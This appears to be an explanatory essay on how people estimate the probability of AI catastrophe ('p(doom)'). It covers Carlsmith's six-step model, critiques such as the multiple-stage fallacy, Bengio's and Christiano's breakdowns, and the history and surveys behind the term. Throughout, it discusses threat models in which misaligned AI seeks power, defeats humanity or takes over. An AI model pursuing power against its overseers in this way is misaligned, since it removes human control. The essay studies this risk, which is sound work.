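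Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning before one that did a trillion dollars of damage, but he also expected the less responsible developers to continue anyway and the others to feel pressure to keep up. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but that much damage is still far less severe than the end of human control, so he put the fifth step at only 40%. He hadn't thought much about the last step.

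He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip a step, such as a takeover by a system somebody builds out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%.

Modest changes to the inputs can move the result that far. Doubling any one input doubles the product, so raising the alignment step from 40% to 80% gives 10%, and raising the disempowerment step to 80% as well gives 21%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, while subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 30% or 50% on questions like these, yet that much doubt about each step changes the answer more than sixfold. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had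 in mind.

The method's main advantage is that other people can put their own numbers into the same six steps. Carlsmith's 2023 *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the estimates of a group of superforecasters. They gave the disempowerment step 5% and the final step 40%. Those two numbers limit the product to 2%, however likely the first four steps are, and the group's overall figure was 1%. The low figure for the final step is partly a judgment about values, because it depends on how good a future without human control could be.

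The superforecasters also answered two less detailed questions. They estimated a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than double their answer to the six-step version, although the later deadline accounts for some of the difference. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their view.

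A critic can also dispute the reasoning behind the steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for this kind of catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, and that none of the leading defenses establishes a strong enough version. A reader who agreed might halve Carlsmith's fourth and fifth figures, which would lower the total to 1.3%.

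### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should make estimates this way. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on his argument, starts with an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

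Silver may have been right to think in August that Trump was unlikely to win, but he made a mistake in the later stages. A candidate who has already won four difficult contests is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances in the fifth should be much better than 50%. Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but people find it hard to adjust enough because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

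Long lists can mislead in other ways. Sometimes a stage proves unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every added stage lowers the estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that ten extra conditions at 99% each would cut an estimate by about a tenth, even if the conditions were as trivial as the universe not having destroyed itself in the meantime.

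Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of whether cryonics would work for him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, that he knew of no other route to revival worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that his first version had so many catch-all categories that they gave him a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons". He still thought the method was good, because businesses routinely estimate what share of potential customers will get through each step toward a purchase, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But nobody can check and correct estimates of an AI takeover against results, as a business can with sales.

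Carlsmith knew of the objection, so he also tried a version with three steps. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the dangerous systems, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones would then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He admitted that this is weak support for the original figure, because he had grown used to the six-step version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also noted that a short chain can err in the opposite direction, because a single step can hide several things that all have to happen.

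### Which outcome needs the long chain?

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organization that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great time pressure, and keep the technology from leaking to others. Governments have to avoid getting in the way. In his model, a single failure can be enough to cause disaster, so there are many separate routes to it.

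*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, makes a related complaint about Carlsmith's report. Lifland thought people would give lower estimates when thinking about avoiding a catastrophe than when thinking about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Whether a person lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety can affect their estimate more than anything they know about AI. Suppose somebody tends to answer 70% when unsure and gives that answer for each of five steps. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 17%. If the steps lead to disaster, p(doom) is 17%, and if they lead to safety, it is 83%.

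Soares expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that his steps are correlated, since a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the next. The chance of survival is therefore higher than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. But he said that listing more problems could not lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that chance was small, and cited the US government's early response to COVID. His figure therefore depends much more on one broad judgment about how well institutions will cope than on the length of his list.

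Stories of doom need several steps too, and it is easy to leave some out. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had treated an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Someone who gives a 90% chance that alignment fails, but only a 50% chance that the resulting AI could defeat humanity, ends up at 45%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. In the board game Go, he wrote, only a year separated the first time an AI beat a professional from the last time a professional beat the best AI. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. The comparison is limited because a Go program can play millions of practice games under fixed rules, while an AI has no equivalent way to practice taking over the world.

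*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates can add up to a large one. When only one of several routes to disaster can happen, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. Ten routes at 5% each make 50%, but if the right figure for each was 2%, the total should have been 20%. People rarely write out the sum. They just call the case for doom "disjunctive" and leave listeners to imagine a large total. It would be better to estimate the chances of disaster and survival separately and check whether they add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the estimates needs more work.

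### Bengio's inputs

A single calculation can include both steps that must all happen and alternative routes to the same outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so reaching 20% requires a further reduction, perhaps for the chance that people manage to defend themselves.

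Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, laid out a fuller version as a poll that anyone can answer. It has four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will give such an AI instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
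- D: if A and either B or C happen, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming neither makes the other more or less likely. Suppose A is 50%, B and C are 30% each, and D is 20%. The bracketed part is then 51%, and the risk is about 20%. If B and C always happened together, the bracketed part would be only 30%, and the risk would fall to 12%.

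Bengio suggested putting these questions to experts, calculating the risk from each expert's answers, and then averaging the results. Averaging the answers first can give a very different figure. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of three necessary steps and a pessimist gives 90%. Their results are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. Averaging their answers first gives 50% for each step, and the product is only 12.5%. People who find one step likely often find the others likely too, and averaging the answers first ignores this pattern.

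All four statements also assume that governments don't change the structure of regulation in any relevant way. The formula therefore estimates the danger if society carries on as before, which should be higher than the danger once people have responded. The timing in A reflects a recent change in Bengio's forecast. He wrote that he had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

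### Separating the outcomes

People kept asking Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, for the probability of a really bad outcome. In his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he answered several versions of the question separately. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows his figures in a diagram.

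| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% later, by smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths from other causes; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

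The rows can't simply be added together, because the first and second both include the 11% for deaths in a takeover. Counting it once, the chance of a takeover or mass death is 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%, and the other 15% brings the total to 46%. In about half of Christiano's takeover scenarios, most humans survive the first ten years. He thought AI systems might care about people a little, but he still expected a world run by such systems to be pretty bad for humans.

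Without a breakdown like this, one person can seem to hold contradictory opinions. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10 to 20%. In early May, Fortune (2023) reported that he had told a podcast there was maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. His April list included figures close to both, for different outcomes, so the gap need not mean that he had become more pessimistic.

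He didn't think any of the figures were precise. He might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, usually without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

The figures also allowed for efforts to prevent a disaster. Christiano told a reader that he would raise his estimate of the chance of a takeover by human-built AI from 15% to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. Anyone comparing his estimate with Bengio's poll would need to account for this. *If Anyone Builds It* calls for several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Two people who both say 80% will disagree about what is worth doing if one thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe and the other thinks people could but won't.

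### Allowing for other people's views

A person who has reached a figure from their own reasoning still has to decide how much weight to give the views of people who disagree. Rationalists call the first figure an independent impression and the figure adjusted for other people's views an all-things-considered estimate. If well-informed people have studied the same arguments and are much less worried, they may know something the more worried person has missed.

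In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said his independent impression was that the risk was more than 50%, but he put it at 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Quoting only one figure can make him sound like a pessimist or a moderate. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives only the first figure, and Grey and Segerie list only the second.

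The size of the adjustment depends on how much a person trusts their own judgment. As an illustration, suppose Hinton's own figure was exactly 50% and he thought other experts were typically at 5%, which is close to the median in some surveys of AI researchers. If w is the weight he gives to his own view, a simple weighted average is

0.50 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w).

To reach 15%, w has to be about 0.22, so he would give other people's views more than three times the weight of his own. That is modest for someone who helped invent the technology. But a person who gave no weight to disagreement would need a reason to think that everyone else was wrong.

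A person forming an estimate also has to choose whose opinions to include. Carlsmith noted that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to correct for this, but said it was difficult. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised the opposite concern about 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organization, which had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10%. Based on private correspondence in 2017, the commenter believed that more than 80% of specialists in the field put the risk of even an existential catastrophe above 10%. The commenter thought 80,000 Hours should at least have told its readers that it disagreed with most specialists. Other people might reasonably give those specialists less weight, since few would enter the field unless they were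 already worried.

Independent impressions take more work to form, but they are more useful for combining many people's estimates, because averaging figures that people have already adjusted toward others' views can count the same opinions twice. Katja Grace explained her own reasoning in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at a 2023 effective altruism conference. The most common feedback was that it made people feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring. Christiano didn't recommend deferring to him. Only his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans build related to his job, and he trusted his other figures even less.

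## From scattered estimates to a standard question

Scholars were estimating the probability of the end of humanity before LessWrong existed. The rationalist community adopted this practice from them, along with the definition of existential catastrophe that most estimates of AI doom now assume. The community kept asking about AI in particular, and eventually gave its estimates a short name, p(doom).

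### Estimates before LessWrong

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity about a 30% chance of dying out from any cause within five centuries, which is roughly 7% per century if the risk is constant.

Leslie was already applying Bayes' rule to extinction. His book defends the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about when humanity will end. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. If each of us is a random pick from everyone who will ever live, a place among the first 100 billion is a thousand times more likely if humanity ends early. A 1% probability of the early ending (odds of 1:99) then rises to about 91% (1,000:99). Philosophers still disagree about whether people may reason as if they were random picks.

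Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the definition of existential catastrophe as either extinction or a lasting loss of prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote that a probability below 25% for such a disaster "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. His 25% was therefore a minimum, covering every cause with no deadline.

He saw AI as one danger among many. In his list of ways the world might end suddenly, ranked roughly from most to least probable, a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

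Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best subjective estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people had to decide with the knowledge they had. LessWrong later took the same view of probability. Its circle overlapped with Bostrom's, as his acknowledgments show by thanking both Leslie and Robin Hanson for comments. Bostrom also suggested that people may give too much credence to dramatic disasters and too little to boring ones, a warning that applies equally to stories of AI takeover.

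The British astronomer Martin Rees reached a wider public in 2003 with a book titled *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He gave civilization only a 50% chance of surviving to 2100, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* Civilization could collapse without everyone dying, so someone could agree with Rees and still think extinction unlikely.

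The Reason article reported on a July 2008 conference in Oxford, which Bostrom thought might be the first to consider the whole range of global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers from an informal survey of participants as a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100, including a 5% chance of extinction through superintelligent AI.

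| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | about 30% | Human extinction | Five centuries | Any |
| Bostrom, 2002 | at least 25% | Existential disaster | None given | Any |
| Rees, 2003 | 50% | End of present civilization | By 2100 | Any |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% | Human extinction | By 2100 | Any |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | Human extinction | By 2100 | Superintelligent AI |

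The participants' median estimate was 10% for an AI disaster that killed at least a million people, 5% for one that killed at least a billion, and also 5% for extinction. For natural pandemics, the corresponding medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. Apparently many participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They didn't say how many people had answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. As a LessWrong commenter later pointed out, most attendees worked on other dangers, such as asteroids and pandemics. AI still made up more than a quarter of the total estimated risk. The survey also had no question about how likely superintelligent AI was by 2100. A person who answered 5% might have thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of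 then killing everyone, or the other way round. Three days after the conference ended, Yudkowsky published his essay against inventing probabilities.

People were still citing these guesses a decade later. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a member of the EA Forum looked for one figure to quote for the risk of extinction this century and settled on about 10%. One source was the 19% from Oxford. Another was the Stern Review, a 2007 British report on the economics of climate change, whose model assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. That compounds to 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100), but it was a modeling assumption, not a forecast. A third was a 2018 Vox article that put the risk at 5 to 19%. The member couldn't work out where the 5% came from, though it may have been the Oxford figure for AI alone.

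Bostrom's estimate also changed in the retelling. *xrisk questions*, a data file of published forecasts, describes it as "probably at or above 25%" but records it as exactly 0.25. It also lists the Metaculus forecast for human extinction by 2100 from July 2019, with a median of 1% and a mean of 8%. A few very high forecasts can pull the mean far above the median, so a writer could truthfully quote either number, though the two would give readers very different impressions.

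### Tyler's p(doom)

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on 25 May 2009. Tyler was replying to "This Failing Earth", a post in which Yudkowsky wondered whether ours was one of the possible Earths that fail. Tyler thought humanity's position looked "pretty sweet". He wrote that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and that the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock had been stuck near midnight for over fifty years.

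Another reader answered that there were now plausible ways for the world to end. Tyler wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". He suggested that people might want attention, and gave Rees's 50% as an example of an estimate that had attracted it. Tyler's phrase therefore began as shorthand for the probability of the world ending from any cause.

By 2010 he was writing it "p(DOOM)" and using it to criticize the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued, roughly, that the people most likely to found or join an organization for preventing doom are those who already think doom is likely. The organization would then seek money and attention, like any other, and since donors give more when they think the danger is greater, it would have a reason to promote a high figure. He concluded that anyone who wanted to know the real value of p(DOOM) should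 ask somebody else.

Other members reacted badly to this, and one of his comments ended with a score of −4. A defender involved with the institute said its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere, and that holding a belief resembling a doomsday cult's was a poor way to gain status. Another member bet that charities for saving earthworms raised more money.

Those replies work fairly well against the suggestion that the institute was motivated by money. They don't answer the point about selection, which doesn't depend on bad faith. One of Tyler's opponents conceded this and agreed that people should look at other sources. But the selection argument can show at most that the institute's figure is a biased sample of opinion, not what the right figure is. Tyler himself allowed that such organizations might help save the world if their fears turned out to be justified.

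Members also noticed that "doom" was ambiguous. *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post, points out that it could even mean the deaths of billions of people, from which humanity might recover.

### Kruel's emails

Tyler's term didn't catch on, but members kept asking for the number. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who used the name XiXiDu on LessWrong and often criticized the site, began emailing researchers to ask about the risks of AI. He continued until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people, most of them AI researchers, along with a few outsiders such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied.

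Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", by which he meant an AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. The probability was conditional on such an AI existing, so a researcher who thought it never would could still answer. Early versions of the question had no deadline, but a later one specified extinction within 100 years.

The answers in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* show how little the researchers agreed on what he was asking. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, said 0.01% for the current century. Hector Levesque said "Low", because if humanity survived everything else that might kill it, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. David Plaisted gave no number and expected people to take precautions. Peter Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. In a separate interview,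 Stan Franklin called the probability "tiny", but added that the harm would be so great that the expected loss was hard to estimate. He asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were half-baked.

Nilsson's figures puzzled several readers. He had given a 90% chance that by 2100 machines could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90% chance that such a machine could make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Together, these estimates imply about an 80% chance of superhuman AI this century. For the total risk to be only 0.01%, the chance that such an AI would kill everyone had to be around 1 in 8,000. One reader defended him by arguing that a machine built to fill orders for office supplies has no reason to want anything else. That position is coherent, and it depends on what goals an AI would have, a question Carlsmith later spent much of his report on.

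Shane Legg's answer, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", was the only one in the early interviews that resembles the p(doom) figures people list today. Legg, who was working on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. The website If Anyone Builds It leaves out the sentence before his answer, in which Legg said he thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. His answer covered only the first year or so after human-level AI, and without that limit it would presumably have been over 50%.

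LessWrong members discussed the wording of the questions at length. Some, including Paul Christiano, worried that the questions would make a bad impression on researchers. Others said that "human-level intelligence" made people think of humanlike robots from films, and suggested asking instead about AI as good as people at activities such as programming, engineering and research. Kruel used similar wording in his later emails. One interviewee who read the discussion complained, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

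Kruel wrote in his emails that he wanted to learn how academics saw the risks. He told LessWrong readers that he also wanted to make the researchers think about the subject, and that it helped that he had no formal connection with the Singularity Institute. But the institute had seen his emails, and he asked it for help with some replies. The series is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers believed. It is better evidence that around 2011 many of them had never considered the question, and that members of LessWrong had begun to think it reasonable to ask a stranger for a probability of extinction. AI Impacts later put similar questions to researchers in proper surveys.

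### Members ask one another

The community also surveyed its own members. Scott Alexander ran most of the early LessWrong surveys, in which respondents gave probabilities under labels such as P(God), P(Aliens) and P(Simulation). They also estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a disaster that killed more than 90% of people, and picked the disaster they thought most likely to kill that many. In the 2013 survey, about 23% chose an engineered pandemic, 15% environmental collapse and 14% unfriendly AI.

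Only about one member in seven ranked AI first, though the site's founder had started it largely because of AI. The question asked members to rank the risks, not to estimate how large each one was, so someone who ranked pandemics first could also have thought AI very dangerous. Even so, the result suggests that the community did not accept Yudkowsky's view of AI from the start.

Yudkowsky wasn't offering a figure. In the forum's early years, two members said they couldn't recall hearing him guess the odds of success, and one added that he had objected to theirs. People close to MIRI were more willing to give numbers. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in the early 2010s, wrote that many of the people most worried about superintelligence were 65 to 85% confident that it would lead to human extinction.

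By about 2019, people working on AI safety were discussing numerical estimates of the risk in some detail. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in an interview with AI Impacts that there was about a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction by working against people, if longtermists made no further effort to prevent it. In the comments afterwards, he put the risk at about 5% if they did make an effort, though he called that number "very made up", even more so than the 10%. When a reader asked what the risk would be with a surprisingly large effort, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, since extra work on top of what he already expected probably wouldn't help much more.

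Shah then noticed that he hadn't allowed enough for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and he added about 4 percentage points to his 5% estimate. The reader joked that people would have to stop citing him as an optimist. He was still optimistic compared with MIRI, where he guessed the median might be around 50%, but he thought that even 5% would put him on the pessimistic side at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

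The exchange includes nearly all the detail that people later complained was missing from p(doom) figures. Shah said which outcome he meant and which kind of AI failure would cause it, and he gave separate numbers for different amounts of effort. He could include this detail, which doesn't fit into a one-line answer, because he was talking at length to someone who kept asking questions.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to collect such views more systematically. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems did not pursue what the people deploying them intended. The median answer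 was 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second, and each mean was about ten points higher.

Someone who thought that no amount of research would help could reasonably give a low answer to the first question and a high answer to the second. Neither question mentioned extinction, and a future in which people live comfortably but achieve a small part of what was possible might count as the outcome they described. *Experts are highly concerned*, part of an online introduction to AI risk, gives a median estimate of 30% for "existential disaster from misaligned AI", taken from a survey of specialists that is apparently this one. That is a fair paraphrase under Bostrom's definition, but a newcomer would probably take it to mean that everyone dies.

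Tyler's point about selection fully applies to Bensinger's sample, and more than 60% of those he contacted didn't answer. The survey still shows how far opinions differed even within that group, since half of the respondents were below the median of 30%.

### The term comes back

In late 2021, MIRI held a series of long written discussions with researchers from other organizations and published them on LessWrong. Shah used "p(doom)" in one of them. A LessWrong user who later searched for the term's origin found no example between Tyler's comments of 2009–2010 and Shah's use. The user thought that Shah had probably come up with it independently, or that people had started saying it in private shortly before.

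Tyler's comment contains the first known use of the term, but there is no evidence that anyone got it from him. The comment had a score of −4, which makes it an unlikely source for a catchphrase eleven years later. Reinventing the term would have been easy, since community members had been writing P(something) in surveys for a decade and "doom" was already their ordinary word for what they feared. The term's origin remains unsettled, partly because searches of public posts can't find what people said at parties in Berkeley.

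By then, pessimism had grown. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. Readers could treat the post as an April Fools' joke, but its argument was serious.

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, the scale he had recommended in 2008, but in bits instead of decibels. Doubling the odds always earns one bit, whether they go from even to 2:1, which raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67%, or from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999, which raises it from 0.01% to 0.02%. Rounded to whole percentages, 0.01% and 0.02% are both 0%. Yudkowsky joked about this, saying that doubling humanity's chances would take them "from 0% to 0%".

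The scale gave people a reason to keep working when success looked almost impossible. He also used it to argue against desperate schemes. He wrote that people who assume an unlikely plan must work, because otherwise everyone dies, stop living in the real world and are then badly placed to use any luck that comes. His argument is about how people should act if they already think survival is very unlikely. The post does little to show that they are right, beyond a few examples of how he expected AI companies to ignore warnings.

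Yudkowsky gave no exact figure, but he said he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, which implied that he now thought it far lower. One reader asked people who were that worried how worried everyone else was. When another researcher estimated a 20% chance of doom in a post, one commenter was grateful and relieved, having expected a figure between 30% and 90%. The commenter knew several people who were "pretty down" after reading Yudkowsky's recent posts.

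Kevin Roose introduced the term "p(doom)" to readers of the *New York Times* in December 2023. By September 2026, insiders usually gave their estimates as p(doom), according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

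## Surveys that put the question to AI researchers

Alexander Kruel personally chose which researchers to email. Katja Grace's Berkeley-based group, AI Impacts, has since asked thousands of AI researchers a similar question, selecting them by a fixed rule. The group is close to the rationalist community. When Grace tested different invitations in 2022, the affiliations she could list included MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Most recipients had no such ties, and the questions don't use the term p(doom).

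### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at certain leading ones and whose email address it can find. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. This rule counts doctoral students with one accepted paper as experts but excludes engineers who build the largest models and don't publish.

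In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and that the team offered payment to get more people to answer. Much of the questionnaire is about other matters. According to TIME's *Katja Grace*, researchers predicted when AI would manage 39 tasks, such as building a website that processes payments, and rated how much 11 bad scenarios worried them.

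Extinction comes up in two places. Since 2016 researchers have had to judge the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They give probabilities for five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst kind. Since 2022 they have also had to give a probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question has three wordings:

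- The general wording asks about any future AI advances and sets no deadline.
- The control wording asks about people's inability to control future advanced AI systems.
- The 100-year wording, new in 2023, is the general one with a limit of 100 years.

The software gives each respondent one of the three wordings at random. The groups should therefore hold similar views on average, and any large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

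### Results from 2016 to 2024

The medians below are for the general wording, except in 2016, when researchers answered only the question about an "extremely bad" outcome.

| Survey | Researchers counted | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong and 29% thought it was probably right, so the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 evidently divided the profession too. In the 2022 survey, the median for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about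 AI in 2022?* notes that a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question and found 2%.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after the researchers answered. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details. The team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies. Almost a quarter of the replies came from people it had invited by mistake, and excluding them left 1,580. On the general wording, the median estimate was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across all three wordings combined, 51% of respondents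 gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The commentator Richard Hanania pointed out how widely these answers varied. A quarter of the researchers were at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above. He wrote that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field can't agree on anything. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. Grace makes a more modest claim. Even if each individual guess is poor, she thinks the surveys disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The spread doesn't weaken her point, since it includes many worried researchers.

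Worry about extinction also didn't lead to agreement about what to do. When asked in 2024 which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Looking at the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things day to day.

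### The people who didn't answer

Nine out of ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 didn't reply. The share of all those invited who would give an estimate of 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower number, to about 95%, if they all would have given at least 10%. How well the results represent everyone invited depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

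People often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part, and Grace accepts that they probably are. People who work on AI safety often know about the survey, and a few have written in to make sure their colleagues were invited. She thinks there are too few of them to matter. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

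This is her best evidence, and it makes it hard to believe that activists produced the result. But it compares respondents only with each other, so it can't detect researchers who don't respond because they find the subject silly.

Grace also has some weaker evidence about them. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey and looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 the response was about the same whichever organizations' logos she used, but she was also changing other parts of the invitation, so this wasn't a proper experiment. In 2024 the team also gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected partly to what such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI down, but twelve people out of many thousands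 are too few to show how common that attitude is.

Uneven response rates among demographic groups skew the results in more than one direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Selection also happens long before the survey, when people choose careers. Someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might well have chosen another career, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

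Response rates this low are common. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median of 26%, but expected only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

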